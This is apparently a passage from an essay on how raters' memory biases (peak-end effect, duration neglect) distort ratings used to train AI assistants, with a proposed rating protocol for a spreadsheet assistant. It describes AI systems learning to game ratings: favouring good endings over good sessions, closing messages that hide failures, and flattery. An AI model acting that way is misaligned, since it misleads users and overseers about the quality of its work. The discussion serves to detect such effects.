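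- Teaching people to calculate the measure also worked, with 10 people per group. When people then moved to a new game, those who had learned to add points still tended to do so, but those who had learned to calculate regret did not. They also reported more trouble concentrating.
- Changing the question had smaller effects. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly towards the sum, but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect on how closely choices matched regret. There were nine people per group.

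Choices that fit the assumption better did not always produce a better reward function. The algorithm learned less from the choices of people who had been taught to compare sums than from those of an untrained group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of inferring the value of each step from sums. In a version of the game that involved chance, one question moved people towards a way of judging that the researchers had not intended.

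None of these experiments measured peak or end effects, but teaching people to add up every step should reduce both the peak-end effect and duration neglect, because adding requires them to count every step rather than only the peak and the end. A company could train paid raters to do this, but it can hardly expect users who need help to take a lesson first. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that, as far as they know, judgements of multi-turn conversations are not yet widely used to train AI models.

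Another objection applies even if the training works. A rater who thinks a session that recovers from failure is better than one that doesn't may be expressing a real preference. Teaching her to add up the turns would remove that preference from the data, so the algorithm couldn't learn it.

### Modelling the rater's memory

A developer could instead accept the ratings as they are and build a reward model that includes the rater's memory. Early and colleagues do this by adding a hidden state h to the usual sum:

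G = Σ R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), where h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t)

At each step, the function δ updates h, which can store anything relevant that has happened so far. For a rater who follows the peak-end rule, h would need to hold the most intense moment so far and the current rating. The model learns both R and δ from scores of whole sessions.

The method did well in simulations. In one task, an agent earned points in a treasure zone only if it had already collected a key. A model without memory couldn't know whether the agent had the key, and its average squared error in predicting the scores was 7.8, compared with 0.4 for the best-performing design overall. That design was also fairly robust to swapped scores. In most tests, the researchers had to swap at least 30 per cent before it did as badly as the model without memory did with correct scores. But a computer produced all the scores, so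 these results don't show that the method can recover a human memory bias.

Fitting a peak-end rater accurately also doesn't solve the problem, as the two six-turn policies from earlier show. One way to assign credit is to work out what the rating would be if the session stopped after each turn, and give the turn the difference it made:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Total |
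|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A: how each turn feels | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 |
| Policy A: credit | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Policy B: how each turn feels | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 29 |
| Policy B: credit | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

The model predicts both ratings perfectly, and a chatbot trained on its credits would learn to behave like policy B. Early and colleagues mention this possibility. In their example, a holiday-planning system learns from customers' star ratings and may use what it has learned about customers' biases to spend more of the budget on the moments that most affect the ratings.

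They leave open whether a system should maximise ratings with the bias included or removed, but argue that the model has to represent the bias either way. This seems right, because a developer who wants to remove the effect of memory first has to separate it from the rest of the rating. A developer can't tell from one rating how a forgotten middle turn felt, but across many sessions, similar replies will sometimes come last, where they have a large effect on the rating. A model could learn from those sessions how such a reply feels, then give it the same credit wherever it appears. The accuracy of this correction would depend on the model's assumptions about memory.

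We also can't tell from the data whether there is a bias to remove. Suppose one user forgets the five poor turns of policy B, and another remembers them but thinks that a session that ends well is good. Both give it a 9, and a model trained on their ratings would treat them alike. Showing both users the transcript might distinguish them, since the first would probably lower her rating and the second would not. But a user who sees the poor turns and neglects them would also keep her rating, so an unchanged rating doesn't prove a considered preference.

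### A protocol for one assistant

Suppose a company runs an assistant that helps people with spreadsheets, and users have 100,000 sessions a month. The company wants to know whether a high session rating reflects a good session, a good ending or a good result. At the start of each session, it randomly assigns the user to one of four groups (all the figures here are invented):

| Sessions per month | During the session | At the end | A week later |
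|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | Momentary ratings | Session rating | Delayed rating |
| 1,500 | Nothing | Session rating | Delayed rating |
| 1,500 | Nothing | Nothing | Delayed rating |
| 91,000 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The two smaller groups are there to test whether the method affects the ratings. If users who gave no momentary ratings rate their sessions differently at the end, the questions during the session are changing the result. If users who gave no session rating give different delayed ratings, the early judgement is influencing the later one, as it did with the garage-sale boxes. If a fifth of users reply after a week, each of these groups would supply 300 delayed ratings, enough to detect a difference of half a point under the same rule of thumb and spread as in the proposed experiment on endings.

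For a session in the largest of the rated groups, the procedure is as follows:

1. After each turn, there is a one in four chance that a small scale appears with the question "How is this going right now?" It runs from −5 to +5, with 0 marked "neither good nor bad". In a typical twelve-turn session, the user sees it three times. After the twelfth turn the chance falls to one in ten, and the company gives those later answers more weight to compensate.
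2. When the user closes the session or writes nothing for ten minutes, the assistant shows a timeline drawn from its records. It asks whether she got what she came for, with "don't know yet" among the answers, and then "On average, how was this session, from beginning to end?" on the same scale.
3. A week later, a message links to the transcript and the finished file. It asks whether she used the result and whether she had to correct anything, then repeats the question about the whole session. The company records the exact delay. If she still doesn't know whether the result was right, it asks again after two months, but only about the result.
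4. The company flags the session if the session rating is at least three points from the average of the momentary ratings, if the delayed rating is at least three points from the session rating, or if the user gives a positive delayed rating to a result that she says was wrong.

People then read a sample of the flagged sessions. The four below would all qualify:

| Momentary average | Session rating | Delayed rating | Result | What the reviewer should look for |
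|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +3 | +3 | Right | A last turn that solved the problem after a long bad stretch |
| −2 | +3 | −3 | Wrong | A closing message that hid a failure |
| +3 | −2 | +2 | Right | A late fault that outweighed good work |
| +2 | +3 | +4 | Wrong | A user who blames herself, or likes a plan because she chose it |

The tax session could be either of the first two. Its momentary and session ratings would be the same whether the return was right or wrong, so the company could tell which it was only from the answer about the result.

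Some sessions will be flagged by chance. If single momentary ratings vary around the session's true average with a standard deviation of 2, the average of three has a standard deviation of about 1.15. If the session rating has a standard deviation of 1, the gap between it and that average has a standard deviation of about 1.5. A gap of at least three points would then occur by chance in about 5 per cent of sessions, or 50 in every 1,000. If the company finds 120 per 1,000, roughly 70 of them need another explanation.

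The company would do better to correct the record of a flagged session than to delete it, for example by marking the thirty bad minutes as a fault and the final formula as a success. Sessions in which all the ratings agree are likely to be short and easy, and an assistant trained only on those would learn little about recovering from a mistake.

Comparing versions of the assistant should be more reliable than judging single sessions. Suppose a new version has the same momentary average (+1.0) and share of correct results (70 per cent) as the old one, but its average session rating rises from +2.0 to +2.6. The company then has a reason to read how the new version ends its conversations before releasing it. The extra 0.6 might come from a useful summary or from a warmer goodbye, and the transcripts would show which.

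This comparison works only if the company keeps the session and delayed ratings out of training. An assistant trained on them would learn to raise them, so they would no longer be an independent check. The company could train on verified results and momentary ratings instead, although momentary ratings can teach flattery. The sign of that would be a momentary average that rose from one version to the next while correct results fell.
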